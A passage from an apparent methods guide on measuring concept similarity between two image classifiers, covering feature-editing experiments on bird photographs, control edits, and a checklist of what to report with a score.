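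They also criticize tests that delete a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. This may not remove the concept completely, may affect other concepts, and can produce activations that no real image would. A network's response to such activations may be a poor guide to how it processes photographs. The replacement test is milder because it inserts plausible values, but the combination can still be unrealistic, such as a strong tail coefficient alongside activations from a bird seen head-on.

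### Editing one feature in the photograph

Editing the photograph and rerunning both models avoids unrealistic activations as long as the edited photograph looks natural. To separate tail from wing, the analyst makes four versions of each photograph, with both features, only the tail, only the wing, or neither, and changes nothing else. The regression keeps the weights it learned on ordinary photographs. With perfect detectors, the tail concept's coefficients would be as follows.

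| Version | Real coefficient | Predicted from a wing-only model | Predicted from a model with tail and wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail and wing | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Tail removed | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wing removed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The wing-only model's score falls from 0.8 to zero, because the edits make tail and wing independent. The other model's score stays at 1. Unlike partial correlation, editing the photographs works even if tail and wing always appear together in the originals. It also handles unlabelled proxies, provided they stay the same when the edit removes the tail.

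Painting over a tail can leave a blurred region or a visible seam, and a model may respond to that flaw rather than to the missing tail. To control for this, the analyst can make an edit of the same size and kind in the background. If removing the tail lowers the predicted coefficient by 0.30 and the control edit lowers it by 0.25, only about 0.05 of the drop is attributable to the tail. Adding an object, as in the pink-square experiment, is usually easier than removing one, and the analyst can do both to see whether the effects agree.

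The same edits can provide evidence about whether the models use the tail to recognize bluejays. If removing the tail lowers the bluejay output in both models, and the control edit doesn't, both use it. If a model's predicted coefficient changes but its bluejay output doesn't, the model encodes the tail without using it.

Some features, such as a bird's posture or the texture of its feathers, are difficult to edit separately. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* suggests an alternative that needs no labels. It uses image inversion to find inputs that one model represents almost identically to real photographs, then trains the connecting layer on those inputs and tests it on ordinary images. To check a concept score, the analyst could look for pairs of images that the second model represents almost identically but that have very different tail coefficients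 in the first. Any prediction from the second model would be wrong for at least one image in each pair. The images may look like noise, though, so a failure on them is harder to interpret than a failure on a photograph with the tail removed.

### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a concept similarity score only if the report states:

- which claim the score is meant to support (information, component or use);
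- the models, layers, extraction method, number of concepts and random seeds, and how much of each model's activations the concepts leave unexplained;
- where the images came from, how the analyst selected them, and the number of whole images as well as patches;
- the type of score, both directions separately, and the spread across concepts;
- the same-model score and the score between seeds, including which stages of training the seeds affected;
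- the scores for untrained networks and shuffled images, the unit of shuffling, and whether each shuffle repeated the step of taking a maximum;
- the suspected proxies, their correlations with the concept, the error rate of their labels, and the score after controlling for them;
- the results of any replacements or edits, with their controls, for all class outputs and not only the top one.
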